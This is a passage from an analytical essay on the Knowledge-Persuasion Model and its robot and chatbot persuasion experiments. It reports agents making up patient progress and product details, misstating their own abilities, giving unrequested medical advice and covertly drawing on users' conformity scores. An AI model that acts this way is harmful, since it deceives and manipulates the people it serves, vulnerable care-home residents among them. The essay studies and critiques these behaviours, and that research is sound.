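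No single feature of a message seems to matter much. Vonschallen and colleagues cite O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken's review of 30 meta-analyses, which found that choices such as whether to tell a story made little difference to persuasiveness. Vonschallen's team concludes that researchers should look at several features together.

Each kind of knowledge lets an agent use certain strategies reliably and truthfully. User-knowledge allows it to tailor its arguments, praise the user for something specific and remind her of past commitments. A robot needs a record of Monday's conversation to say truthfully, "On Monday you told me you wanted to walk to the garden by yourself," though a language model without that record can still make the conversation up. Self-knowledge sets the agent's role and tone, so a robot acting as a coach may urge the user on where a companion would chat. Context-knowledge supplies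 facts for the agent's arguments, such as what today's exercises are for or who else is coming.

### From behaviour to response

The KPM is based on the assumption that persuasion is more effective when the user has a more favourable attitude to the message and the agent. This assumption comes from older theories of persuasion and technology acceptance. In *Knowledge is power?*, for example, participants rated whether the agent was trustworthy, competent, likeable, motivating and suitably assertive.

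The chain ends with persuasion effectiveness, which covers feelings, beliefs and behaviour. If the topic is fitness, a user might come to like exercise more, learn something about it, or do a workout. One of these effects can occur without the others, as when a resident goes to physiotherapy but hates it.

The table gives the indicators for each part, meaning the things that researchers can vary or measure. Vonschallen and colleagues call the list preliminary.

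| Part of the model | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Role and personality |
| User-knowledge | User's personality, preferences and interests, emotion, expertise |
| Context-knowledge | Topic, ways of persuading, physical environment |
| Message characteristics | Length, number and quality of arguments |
| Message delivery | Emotion in face and voice, gestures |
| Attitude to the message | Perceived quality of the message and its delivery |
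| Attitude to the agent | Trust, liking, acceptance |
| Persuasion effectiveness | Change in feelings, beliefs or behaviour |
| Context: agent | Embodiment, appearance, functions, authority |
| Context: task | Difficulty, type, rewards |
| Context: user | Background, attitude to such agents, conformity, motivation, expertise |
| Context: research environment | Room temperature, presence of others, laboratory or everyday setting |

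Room temperature is relevant because some agents can sense or change their surroundings. A robot could turn up the heating before making a request, and a transcript of its words would not show this.

### One patient, one more fact at a time

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) worked through a case much like the care-home resident's. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, the role of a robot that comes to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy. They wrote the patient's four lines in advance. The patient is first not in the mood, then still not up for it, then has knee pain, and finally seems to have the flu. These lines are the same in every dialogue, so any difference between the robot's replies must come from the knowledge the researchers added or from chance. They set the model to vary its wording little, but they generated each of the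 14 dialogues only once, so chance could still explain any single line.

The basic prompt told the model that it was a social robot, that its goal was to persuade, and that it was entering the room to accompany someone to physiotherapy. It also explained how to indicate facial expressions and speaking speed. An earlier version of *Never say never* prints the resulting dialogue in full. With a neutral face, the robot calls physiotherapy a step towards recovery and better health, and asks what is bothering the patient. It responds to the knee pain by suggesting a talk with the physiotherapist, who might adjust the session, and to the flu by recommending rest. The prompt contained no arguments for physiotherapy, so they must have come from the model's training.

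The researchers also gave the robot knowledge about itself. When they told it that it was outgoing, vibrant and enthusiastic, it used more varied facial expressions and said it was excited to support the patient. When they told it to be assertive instead, it opened with "Let's head out together, shall we?" and warned the patient that "skipping your session might set you back in your progress". Nobody had told this robot about any progress. The warning may have been a reasonable guess, but it sounded as if the robot had been present at earlier sessions.

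The researchers then gave the robot user-knowledge, starting with the patient's age, 85. They report that the robot responded to the first refusal by asking why the patient was reluctant in only two of the 14 dialogues, and that it was given the patient's age in both. They suggest that this information may have made it more responsible. The evidence for this is weak, because the robot with the basic prompt asked much the same question at the same point and had not been given the age. The effect was clearer when the robot had all the available knowledge and said physiotherapy would help with "playing with grandchildren". The prompt gave the patient's age but did not mention grandchildren, and an 85-year-old who has none might find this painful to hear.

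The other piece of user knowledge was that the patient had worked as an administrative assistant. In one of the fuller combinations of knowledge, the robot complimented the patient by saying this job must have kept them busy and active. When it knew only the patient's age and profession, it was the least pushy in one respect, since it never argued for the benefits of physiotherapy, and it accepted the second refusal with "That's alright." So knowing more about someone doesn't necessarily make an agent press harder.

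Context-knowledge had less effect. Telling the robot that it was ten in the morning changed only its greeting. A paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy led to more detailed arguments earlier in some conversations, but the robot had argued for the benefits in nearly every dialogue anyway. The paragraph listed benefits such as pain relief, better mobility and fewer injuries, but did not cover when a patient should skip a session.

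When given every piece of knowledge, the robot answered the complaint about the knee by saying that physiotherapy could be very beneficial for knee pain, and strongly recommended an adjusted session. With the basic prompt, it had been more careful. The paragraph on benefits may have contributed, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the robot also strongly recommended an adjusted session in a dialogue where it had only been told to be expressive and assertive. Nobody had told it that physiotherapy would help this knee or that an adjusted session was available. The researchers acknowledge that such advice could have harmed a patient.

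A language model has already learned most of what a general paragraph about physiotherapy would tell it. The researchers therefore suggest giving it information it could not have learned in training, such as the content of the coming session. The model needs this kind of information to give the care-home resident the honest reply, "Today's exercises are for your legs".

The patient's lines were fixed, so the dialogues don't show the last step of the process. A real resident would judge both the argument about her knee and the robot making it, and then go or stay. The context would include how much her knee hurt and what she thought of robots in general.

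### What researchers need

Vonschallen and colleagues set four conditions for using the KPM in research. The first is that researchers must be able to adjust the agent's knowledge through its prompt, retrieved documents or fine-tuning. If only the company can change a commercial chatbot's instructions, researchers can study it with the KPM only by adding information in the conversation.

Researchers must also be able to observe the agent's behaviour, so they need transcripts in which they can count gestures and arguments or identify strategies. Even a study that measures only how people respond should check that agents with different knowledge behaved differently. Otherwise, a finding that user-knowledge had no effect might just mean that the agent ignored it, as ChatGPT sometimes ignored the patient's age and profession.

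Users' responses, in turn, must be measurable. Attitudes require questionnaires, while behaviour can be as simple as whether someone complied. *Knowledge is power?* uses a finer measure, in which people divide a fixed amount of time or money among three options, talk to an agent that promotes one of them, and divide it again:

persuasion effectiveness = (final amount − initial amount) / (maximum amount − initial amount)

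Suppose someone has six hours a week for exercise and spends one on cardio. If she raises this to five after talking to an agent that promotes cardio, the result is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 80%. Dividing by the most hours she could have added makes results comparable between people with different starting points. The result is negative if she cuts her cardio hours instead.

Finally, researchers must define and control the context. They should keep the robot and the setting the same for everyone, document which AI model they used, and collect data on user attributes that might explain the results. If they changed the model along with the prompt, they would also change the agent's embedded knowledge and could not tell which change affected the results.

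### Motivating without manipulating

Vonschallen and colleagues want agents to motivate people rather than manipulate them, and they hope to encourage this by choosing what an agent knows. Part of their approach is to withhold some user- and context-knowledge. *Never say never* discusses restricting access to "sensitive or strategically exploitable knowledge". It gives no list, but a resident's conformity score would seem to qualify, as would instructions on how to apply pressure. A robot without the score might still tell the resident "Everybody else on your floor is going this morning", but it could not choose those words on the basis of her tendency to conform.

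The researchers also want to give the agent accurate knowledge of its subject. An agent that has to persuade without facts tends to make them up. In *Knowledge is power?*, agents without information about the task recommended smoothies that were not on the nutrition plan's menu and quoted growth forecasts for companies that the researchers had invented. Accurate knowledge should make such fabrications less common. To provide it, the researchers suggest retrieval from a curated collection of documents, along with human oversight of the system. This is their most straightforward proposal because it addresses a known cause of false statements. It would help prevent claims like the invented stroke benefit, but not guilt trips that use only true statements.

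An agent should also stay within its limits. Some agents in the same experiment promised to be available whenever the participant needed further help, although they could not be. The revised version of the KPM paper describes agents that encourage users to seek professional help instead of giving the advice themselves, and predicts that this will reduce harmful persuasion while still promoting therapy. Referring users to professionals would also stop a robot from giving advice as if it had a physiotherapist's authority.

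The last proposal is to keep the agent's character consistent. Language models can drift between personalities during a conversation, possibly in ways that help them reach their goal. If a robot is gentle until the resident refuses and then turns stern, she may well feel that the gentleness was a tactic. *Knowledge is power?* recommends a personality that is consistently careful or respectful. This is sensible, because consistency alone is not much of a safeguard when an agent could be consistently pushy.

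Vonschallen and colleagues present controlling what an agent knows as a complement to filtering its output and training it to behave well. They also call for informed consent, secure and anonymised storage of personal data, and arrangements that let people step in when an agent behaves irresponsibly.

The first version of the KPM paper, from February 2026, was purely conceptual and said that experiments had yet to establish how the parts of the model relate to one another. The revised paper adds a preliminary evaluation and more on safeguards and preventing manipulation. It also strengthens the claim that an agent promoting healthier lifestyles "may require" knowledge for personalised persuasion, changing the wording to "will require".

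Under this proposal, an operator decides item by item what an agent should know, rather than keeping it ignorant. A care home resident's age can help a robot recommend safer exercises, but it can also lead the robot to appeal to grandchildren she may not have. Vonschallen and colleagues expect the right selection to differ between a care home and a university, and leave experiments to determine what each agent should know. Those experiments will need a separate judgement about which of the agent's replies were manipulative, because the KPM measures success by how far people were persuaded.

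## What happened when the model was tested?

Vonschallen and colleagues have tested parts of the KPM in two studies. The physiotherapy study in *Never say never* mainly shows how an agent's messages vary with its knowledge. In the online experiment in *Knowledge is power?*, participants talked to an agent themselves, and the researchers measured whether the participants changed their choices.

### When the robot stopped pressing

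In the physiotherapy study, Vonschallen and colleagues scripted a patient who gives better and better reasons for staying in the room, to see whether the robot would motivate the patient without forcing them. The table shows how GPT-3.5 responded across the 14 dialogues, each with a different combination of knowledge.

| Patient's reason | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| Not in the mood | Did not back off in any dialogue |
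| Still not up for it | Asked what was wrong in 8, strongly recommended going in 4 (including 2 of those 8), backed off in 4 |
| Knee pain | Suggested an adjusted session in 11, offered something else in 3 |
| Flu | Stopped persuading in all 14 |

The robot always stopped when the patient had flu, which is reassuring, but this is the easy case because hardly anyone thinks a patient with flu should exercise. Knee pain is harder, because exercise helps some painful knees and makes others worse. In three dialogues, the robot still strongly recommended an adjusted session without evidence that it would help.

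Mentioning the pain could restart the persuasion. In three of the four dialogues where the robot backed off after the second refusal, it suggested an adjusted session after the patient mentioned the knee pain. Pain gives the patient a better reason than a bad mood for staying in the room, but it is also a problem the robot can try to solve. The researchers think the robot backed off too early in all four, since carers and physiotherapists favour three attempts.

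The robot's knowledge does not explain much of this pattern. After the second refusal, four robots strongly recommended going. One of them knew only that it was ten in the morning, in addition to the basic prompt. The time gives no reason to press harder, so this was probably chance. Two of the others knew that the patient was 85, although the researchers write that the robot did not try to persuade the patient if it knew their advanced age.

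The researchers conclude that the robots generally acted responsibly and did not manipulate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they sorted the robots' sentences into categories such as expressing empathy, offering support and promoting benefits, with no category for guilt or false statements. In three dialogues, the robot mentioned the patient's progress in therapy, though it had no information about it. A patient who goes to therapy because she fears losing progress the robot made up is in much the same position as the resident who hears the invented stroke figure.

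The researchers also checked how much the results depended on chance. They generated five of the dialogues another 100 times each with GPT-3.5, and did the same with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared the wording with the originals, using a measure on which 0 means no words in common. The new dialogues from GPT-3.5 scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and those from the other two models scored between 0.56 and 0.69. A prompt that did not mention physiotherapy produced a score of only 0.30.

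The vocabulary is fairly stable, but the check doesn't show whether the robot would press and back off at the same points if the researchers ran the study again. A robot that recommends a session for a sore knee uses many of the same words as one that recommends skipping the session because of the knee.

### What 27 observers thought

In July 2024, 27 Swiss adults read those five dialogues online and rated all 25 of the robot's messages. Each dialogue came from a different version of the robot: one with the basic prompt, one that was expressive, one that was both expressive and assertive, one that knew the patient's age and profession, and one that knew the time and the benefits of physiotherapy. The researchers measured persuasiveness by how strongly the observers agreed with the statement "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot."

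Messages that seemed more assertive also seemed much more persuasive (a standardised effect of 0.735), while expressiveness had a smaller effect (0.175). The personality prompts made the robot seem more persuasive by making it seem more assertive and expressive, an indirect effect of 0.288. Knowing the patient's age and profession had a smaller indirect effect (0.121), and context-knowledge made no detectable difference.

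Part of the strong link with assertiveness comes from the wording of the questionnaire. One of the four statements measuring assertiveness was "The message is motivating", and someone who agrees with that will probably also say the message would have convinced them.

The study produced 675 ratings, but it is smaller than that number suggests because the observers were comparing only five texts. Only one dialogue represented user-knowledge, so its effect could be due to the wording the model happened to produce that time. The robot in that dialogue never argued for the benefits of physiotherapy, yet observers found it slightly more assertive than the basic one, which is hard to explain if they were judging how firmly it pressed the user.

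The observers were also unlike the patient. They were 36 years old on average, and all but one described their own experience of physiotherapy as positive. They rated the robot's reply to the patient having the flu as well, but the robot no longer argues for going at that point, so it is unclear what being "convinced" would mean there.

### An agent that argues for the least popular option

The online experiment comes closer to real persuasion. In April and May 2025, Vonschallen and colleagues had people in Germany and Switzerland chat by text with "Charlie", an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini and showed its gestures in short videos of a Pepper robot. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded 47, more than half of them because they had not interacted with Charlie, for reasons such as server problems. The remaining 113 had 297 conversations. Their average age was 28, and 81 were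 women.

Each person made three hypothetical decisions, about fitness, nutrition and investment. In the fitness task, they divided six hours among cardio, strength and flexibility training. Charlie then argued for whichever option they had given the least, and they decided again. The researchers scored each shift as a share of the largest possible increase. Raising cardio from one hour to five, for example, counts as 80%, because it adds four of the five remaining hours.

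The researchers gave every agent a role and a task. Some agents also had a personality prompt that made them outgoing, conscientious, calm, expressive and assertive but respectful. Others had information about the person, including their age, their tendency to conform, their interest in the topic and transcripts of their earlier chats with Charlie. The researchers told these agents to use the information only implicitly, to avoid seeming intrusive. That instruction matters if manipulation is understood as hidden influence. A third group had details of the options, such as what each training plan contained.

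People moved at least some resources in the direction Charlie suggested in 45.8% of conversations, and the average shift was 8.6%. For someone who had given cardio one hour, that would be an extra 26 minutes. Since more than half of the conversations produced no shift in Charlie's direction, the shifts in that direction must have averaged at least 19%.

These figures do not show how much of the change Charlie caused, because nobody made the decision twice without talking to it. An option that starts with the fewest hours has more room to rise than to fall, so reconsidering the decision might have been enough to raise its hours. This matters less when comparing agents with different knowledge, because they all argued for the least popular option.

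| What Charlie knew | Average shift | Effect on attitude to Charlie | Indirect effect on shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the basics | 6.4% | (comparison) | (comparison) |
| Self-knowledge | 10.3% | 0.181 (inconclusive) | 0.060 (inconclusive) |
| User-knowledge | 11.0% | 0.219 | 0.073 |
| Context-knowledge | 9.3% | 0.329 | 0.109 |

In the fitness example, the gap between the basic agent and the one with user-knowledge is about 14 minutes. In the table, the agents with self-knowledge produced a larger average shift than those with context-knowledge, yet the researchers report an effect for context-knowledge but not for self-knowledge. This is because, in their main analysis, they examined how the knowledge worked as well as how far people shifted.

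### From liking the agent to changing the plan

The researchers used a path model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate three things: how much more favourably people rated Charlie when it had a given kind of knowledge, how much more favourably they rated its messages when they rated Charlie more highly, and how much further they shifted when they rated the messages more highly. Multiplying the three standardised estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the influence that passes through people's attitudes. For user-knowledge, this is 0.219 × 0.874 × 0.380, or about 0.073. For context-knowledge, the first number is 0.329 and the result is 0.109.

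These effects are small. User-knowledge added about 4 percentage points to the shift through people's attitudes, and context-knowledge added about 6. The data are compatible with anything from almost 0 to 8 points for user-knowledge and from almost 0 to 12 for context-knowledge.

The corresponding estimate for self-knowledge was about 3 points, with a range from roughly −2 to 8. This does not rule out an effect of the agent's personality. The researchers simulated 1,000 repeats of the study and found that a study of this size would detect an effect as large as their estimate only about 40% of the time. The personality prompt may also have changed Charlie too little, since the model may be outgoing and assertive without it.

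Few studies of AI persuasion try to measure what happens between the message and the decision. Hölbling and colleagues found that they report almost nothing but outcomes. Still, the way this model joins its links has a weakness. Charlie had the same kinds of knowledge in all three of a person's conversations, so differences in knowledge can only explain differences between people. The later links come from comparing each person's conversations with one another, and they show that people shifted more in conversations where they liked Charlie's messages more. Multiplying the links assumes that people who like Charlie more in general also shift more than other people do, but these comparisons don't show that.

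Only 12.7% of the variation in shifts was between people, and the rest was between conversations with the same person. Charlie's knowledge of itself, the user and the topic could therefore explain at most about an eighth of the variation.

The results also depend on how the researchers measured attitudes. Their questionnaire asked about Charlie's body language, which is odd for a text chat with video clips. When they left out those questions, the model fitted slightly better, but some conclusions changed. The total effect of context-knowledge, which includes any influence that does not pass through attitudes, was no longer statistically significant. Self-knowledge now had a significant direct effect on people's choices, even though it had no detectable effect on what they thought of Charlie.

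The researchers suggest that a persuasive personality may work even if people don't particularly like or trust the agent, perhaps through subliminal processes. It is also possible that people consciously noticed something the questionnaire did not ask about.

In the revised KPM paper, Vonschallen and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary validation and acknowledge its low statistical power. But they write that user- and context-knowledge increased persuasion, without mentioning that the total effect of context-knowledge depended on the choice of questions.

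The experiment provides almost no evidence on combining different kinds of knowledge. Because many people dropped out, the researchers filled the four main groups first, with 20 to 26 people in each. The four groups whose agents combined two or three kinds of knowledge had between two and eight people each. If the averages in the table describe only the main groups, these other 22 people must have shifted by about 6% on average, no more than people who talked to the basic agent. This could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the effects add up.

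### What Charlie said to people

The main test linked knowledge directly to people's attitudes. It skipped the KPM's middle step, the agent's behaviour, because the researchers knew of no reliable way to measure persuasive behaviour. To partly fill this gap, they coded the agent's messages in 72 of the conversations, from 24 people.

Knowledge changed what Charlie said. Context-knowledge raised the share of its messages containing a specific argument, such as a health benefit, from 59.2% to 84.6%. User-knowledge raised that share from 62.1% to 79.2%, and the share containing a personalised argument from 17.8% to 48.1%. With self-knowledge, Charlie asked people for their opinion less often, told them how to divide their resources more often, and complimented them more.

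The coders marked 26 passages in which Charlie said something false about the options, such as specific details it invented when it had none, and 22 in which it misdescribed its own abilities.

It is less clear that better arguments changed people's minds. People rated Charlie's messages lower when it used more generic arguments, such as the claim that spreading resources evenly is good. But the analysis found no relationship between either generic or specific arguments and how far people shifted, though with only 72 conversations it could easily have missed one. The experiment therefore supports the step from knowledge to behaviour much better than the step from behaviour to persuasion.

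Compliments were the only coded behaviour with a detectable link to people's choices. The estimate implies a shift about 12 percentage points larger when every message contains a compliment than when none does. However, the compliments may have been a result of successful persuasion rather than a cause, because Charlie mostly paid them when people were already agreeing with it. When people resisted, it tended to say that it understood their choice, and people rated its messages lower in conversations where it said this often. To find out whether compliments persuade people, researchers would have to randomize when the agent pays them.

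### Imaginary choices and old models

Participants in the online experiment did not have to exercise or risk any money. Someone who adds half an hour of cardio to a plan on a screen may not actually do it, and the experiment did not follow people up. The researchers point out that the test may also have underestimated persuasion, because people tend to stay close to their first answer.

The task is also quite different from encouraging someone to do what she already wants. Charlie argued for the option the person had liked least, whether or not it was good for them. A resident who wants to walk to the garden but needs some encouragement might respond very differently, as might someone with a robot standing in her room.

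Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini could follow personality prompts more closely or make up fewer details, and either change could alter the results. The researchers argue that using a small model should not have mattered much, because persuasiveness grows slowly with size. Size does seem to have a limited effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points of opinion change. But they also compared two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size, and the difference in opinion change between those was larger than 1.6 points.

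### Earlier and later experiments

No independent team seems to have repeated either study. The closest thing to a replication is an earlier pilot by the same group. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) had 12 people talk aloud to a real Pepper robot about how to divide money among charities, lessons in a school timetable and ingredients in a meal. People complied in 22 of 36 attempts, and the option the robot argued for gained 32% on average.

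The pilot seems to have measured growth relative to the starting amount, so its result does not show that a physical robot is four times as persuasive as Charlie. Raising a charity's share from 20 to 30 francs out of 100 would count as 50% on that measure, but only 12.5% on the online experiment's measure.

The pilot also tested a form of self-knowledge by telling some of the robots that they were wearing a blazer and glasses. People complied with these robots in 9 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 of 12 for robots without clothes. But the unclothed robots moved more resources on average, possibly because of two unusual participants, and a sample of 12 is too small to show which robots were more persuasive. One participant said the robot was not persuasive at all, yet followed all three of its suggestions. This mismatch is a reason to be wary of the ratings in the physiotherapy study, where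 observers reported only whether the robot would have convinced them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a larger experiment by another team, whose results point in a different direction. In it, 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Some versions explained their points with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral version, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive on its own, but a version that combined them did about as well as the neutral one.

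Although the experiment did not test the KPM, it is relevant to the model because tailoring depends on user-knowledge and self-knowledge can supply traits like warmth. The conflict with the results for Charlie may come from how the agents used information about the person. Charlie could choose arguments to suit the person and was instructed not to reveal this. Yazan and colleagues gave every assistant the same arguments, and the tailored versions said they were drawing on the person's background. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study of political persuasion found that personalisation helped, but by less than half a point.

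Other research casts doubt on the KPM's assumption that people who like an agent more will do more of what it suggests. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations. Varying a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect how much they gave. Yazan and colleagues found that the features that affected people's confidence in the experts did not detectably affect their decisions about the budget.

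User-knowledge can also backfire if it is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 study of donation appeals, messages written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones. A robot that knows only that a patient is 85, and so talks about playing with grandchildren, may therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't know her age.

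## Can controlling what an agent knows keep it from manipulating?

Vonschallen and colleagues want the KPM to explain why some agents persuade better than others, and they hope it will also help designers build agents that motivate people without manipulating them. To do that, the model would have to help an operator recognise manipulation, or at least make it less likely. It seems better suited to the second.

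### An explanation without a verdict

Vonschallen and colleagues say that manipulation should be avoided but do not define it, and none of the KPM's indicators distinguishes a manipulative reply from an honest one. A researcher can count the arguments in a message, rate their quality and note whether it uses social proof without learning whether the agent was informing the resident or exploiting her.

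A defender can fairly answer that the KPM is an explanatory model and need not contain ethics, just as an account of how a sedative works need not include the rule that a doctor needs the patient's consent. Vonschallen and colleagues refer repeatedly to social norms and ethical standards, so they presumably expect people who use the model to supply them. But the model still has to include the behavior those norms govern. If a hospital forbids agents to exploit personal traits in secret, researchers need to record whether an agent did so, and the KPM has no variable for it.

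The KPM's measure of success raises a similar problem, because persuasion effectiveness counts any change in the direction the agent argued for. In the online experiment, Charlie sometimes quoted growth forecasts it had made up. A participant who moved money because they believed one would have raised Charlie's score, as would a participant who took up flexibility training for a good reason. Vonschallen and colleagues also let participants read detailed descriptions of the options before they first divided their hours or money, so some of those first choices were probably well informed, but Charlie's score still rose when it talked people out of them.

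A neutral measure is still useful, because nobody can tell how dangerous an agent is without knowing how strongly it moves people. The researchers also suggest looking for knowledge that makes agents less persuasive, which could help weaken malicious ones. But someone first has to decide which agents are malicious, and the score doesn't help with that, because an agent can score high by giving excellent advice or by lying well.

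### Knowledge that serves care and exploitation

Information that helps an agent look after someone usually also helps it take advantage of them. For example, an agent that knows what someone fears can address the fear with evidence or exploit it. Vonschallen and colleagues cite a study in which chat agents were better at changing people's views of genetically modified food when given information about their backgrounds and the risks they perceived.

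The same is true of emotions. The KPM paper describes how information about a user's emotions can make an agent more empathetic and so increase trust. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. A kind tutor and an unscrupulous advertiser could both want to know that a teenager feels useless, and the KPM would class this information as user-knowledge in both cases.

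The online experiment is a more awkward case. Before the chats, participants filled in an 11-item conformity questionnaire, which Vonschallen and colleagues describe as a measure of general susceptibility to social influence. The agents with user-knowledge received the results and an instruction to use such information only implicitly.

Following that instruction could be simple tact, as when a nurse doesn't recite a patient's file to her, but on the hidden-influence account such tact is hard to tell from concealment. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give an example of manipulation in which people are told what others have decided in order to trigger their disposition to conform. An agent with a goal, a score for the user's susceptibility and an instruction not to mention that score has all it needs to manipulate in this sense.

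It is unknown whether Charlie did so, because the coders had a category for personalised arguments but none for social proof. The conformity score also came with the person's age, interests and earlier conversations, so the experiment cannot isolate the score's effect. People who scored higher on conformity were not detectably easier to persuade, although a study of 113 people could easily miss a modest difference.

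The study had substantial ethical safeguards. Participants had given informed consent, an ethics committee had approved the study, and all the choices were hypothetical. Psychologists often withhold part of an experiment's purpose because people behave differently when they know it, then explain it afterwards. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Vonschallen and colleagues do not describe a debriefing or report whether participants knew that Charlie would receive their conformity scores, but they may have debriefed and informed participants without mentioning it.

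Even so, consent and debriefing do not make an influence less hidden at the time. A participant who consents still doesn't know which remark plays on which of her traits, and the debriefing comes after the remark has had its effect. These safeguards do limit the harm and give people a chance to revise what they believe. But a care home that copied the experiment's prompt would not automatically copy the safeguards, and its staff probably would not explain to a resident after every session why the robot mentioned her neighbours.

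Hidden influence might also reduce people's autonomy less than critics fear. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that such a loss has to be shown with empirical evidence. Experiments like the one with Charlie could provide some of that evidence. Researchers could ask participants why they changed their plans, tell them what the agent knew, and see how many want to change back.

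### One fact used in three ways

Suppose the resident's file records that she tends to conform, and everyone else on her floor really is going to physiotherapy. The care home can keep the trait from the robot, or let the robot use it openly or covertly.

| The trait | What the robot says | What the KPM predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | "Today's exercises are for your legs." | Less tailoring, so probably a little less persuasion |
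| Used openly | "Your file says you often go along with the group. The others are going, but what would you like?" | More tailoring, with an effect that depends on how she takes the disclosure |
| Used covertly | "Everybody else on your floor is going this morning." | More tailoring, with no disclosure that might put her off |

Even if the trait is withheld, the robot may still mention the neighbours, because a language model's training data includes many appeals to what everyone else is doing, and it may produce one for any resident. But the resident's difficulty resisting such appeals would not be the robot's reason for using one. The KPM can distinguish the two cases because the robot has the trait in only one of them. This is an advantage over a filter that checks only the robot's words, which would miss the difference.

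The KPM handles the difference between open and covert use less well, because the robot has the same user-knowledge in both cases. If the robot uses the trait openly, the resident can correct the file, object to it, or allow for her tendency to follow the group. The robot could also use the trait to protect her, by asking what she wants before it mentions anybody else. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judge nudges similarly, by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or try to correct it. In the KPM, openness can matter only through its effect on her attitudes and choice.

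This could mislead a designer. If the resident finds the disclosure creepy and likes the robot less, the KPM predicts that covert use will persuade her better. Two experiments hint at this, since tailoring seems to have helped Charlie, which did not disclose it, but not the assistants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, which did. However, the experiments differ in many other ways. A designer who chose the version with the highest persuasion effectiveness might well choose the one that hides what it is doing.

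### Facts the agent can recover

Deleting the trait from the file protects the resident only if the robot cannot learn it some other way. The resident might reveal it in conversation, for example by saying "I'll do whatever the others do." In the online experiment, agents without user-knowledge still personalised nearly a fifth of their messages, using what people had told them in the same conversation.

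An agent might also infer a trait that nobody mentions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites studies in which language models inferred people's personality traits from social media posts and interview transcripts, and proposes doing the same during a live conversation, for uses such as hiring. However, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on real interview transcripts and found that their estimates were consistent but agreed poorly with standard psychological tests. Newer models may do better, and neither paper is specifically about conformity. Even if the robot wrongly takes the resident for a conformist, it may still put pressure on her.

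An agent learns much of what it knows about persuasion from its training data. In the physiotherapy study, the basic prompt named no persuasive strategy, yet Vonschallen and colleagues found that the robot expressed empathy in all 14 dialogues. It also gave medical advice in three of them, such as using cool packs for the knee, which none of the prompts mentioned. Removing a list of pressure tactics from a prompt might therefore change very little. The researchers acknowledge that the online experiment varied only situated knowledge, and they call for research on fine-tuning, which can change what the model itself has learned.

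Withholding a fact still makes exploitation harder, though not impossible. The robot can use a score in a file before it has said a word, and the score stays there for years. To guess the trait, the robot has to talk with the resident, who has some control over what she says but may not know that the file exists. A care home could also delete old conversations. In the online experiment, 40% of the personalised messages drew on earlier chats, so a robot that started each day without them would be much less able to tailor what it says. It would also lose information that helps it serve her, such as her wish to walk to the garden by herself.

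### True statements, badly chosen

A well-informed agent can mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose the robot knows that today's exercises strengthen the legs, that several residents were sore for two days after the last session, and that a concert starts in the garden at half past ten. If it tells a resident only about the legs, what it says is true, but she decides whether to attend without knowing about the soreness or the concert. Some omissions are harmless, and a reminder that covered everything would be useless. But a robot whose goal is to get her to attend is likely to omit reasons not to, and the more it knows, the more true statements it can choose from.

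One-sided information can be as persuasive as a chatbot. In the health part of DeepMind's experiments, cards that favoured one supplement strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the model with only a hidden goal did.

A designer could respond by giving the robot more knowledge, including the usual reasons for skipping a session and the rule "You always mention the main reason against going." Vonschallen and colleagues count an agent's expected behaviour as part of its self-knowledge, so even this rule is knowledge in the KPM's sense. Defining knowledge this broadly preserves the approach, but it means that controlling what an agent knows includes telling it how to behave. Any instruction in a prompt, such as "You never mislead residents", then becomes an application of the KPM, and the model does not help designers decide which instructions to write.

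Agents do not follow such rules reliably either. Charlie sometimes failed to promote the option it was supposed to, drifted to unrelated topics or made arithmetic errors. An agent with these faults could also fail to mention the soreness.

### What the approach does achieve

Controlling what an agent knows seems most useful against false statements. An agent that has the menu should be less likely to recommend a smoothie that is not on it. Vonschallen and colleagues do not report how many false statements each type of agent made, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

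Personal information can also make advice safer, which is a reason not to withhold all of it. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that people can see that a patient is old, whereas an agent may not know this unless someone tells it. A robot that does not know the resident is 85 might recommend exercises suited to a forty-year-old. The operator has to ask what each fact is for. Her age and bad knee are clearly useful in physiotherapy, but her conformity score is much harder to justify unless the robot would actually use it to protect her from pressure.

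Telling Charlie more about its limits might also have stopped it from promising help it could not give, but this is untested. The basic prompt already gave Charlie some information about its functions, so a warning about its limits would probably have to be explicit.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that people can inspect a prompt and a file. The resident's daughter could read them and ask why the robot has a conformity score. She and the manager could then delete the score without first agreeing whether any particular sentence was manipulative. Deleting a fact is also more reliable than telling the agent not to use it, since Charlie followed instructions unevenly. And if the model runs on the care home's own computers, as Vonschallen and colleagues suggest, the file doesn't have to leave the building.

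Still, a harmless-looking prompt can produce manipulative replies. This happened when the DeepMind researchers gave their model only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

### Other ways of preventing manipulation

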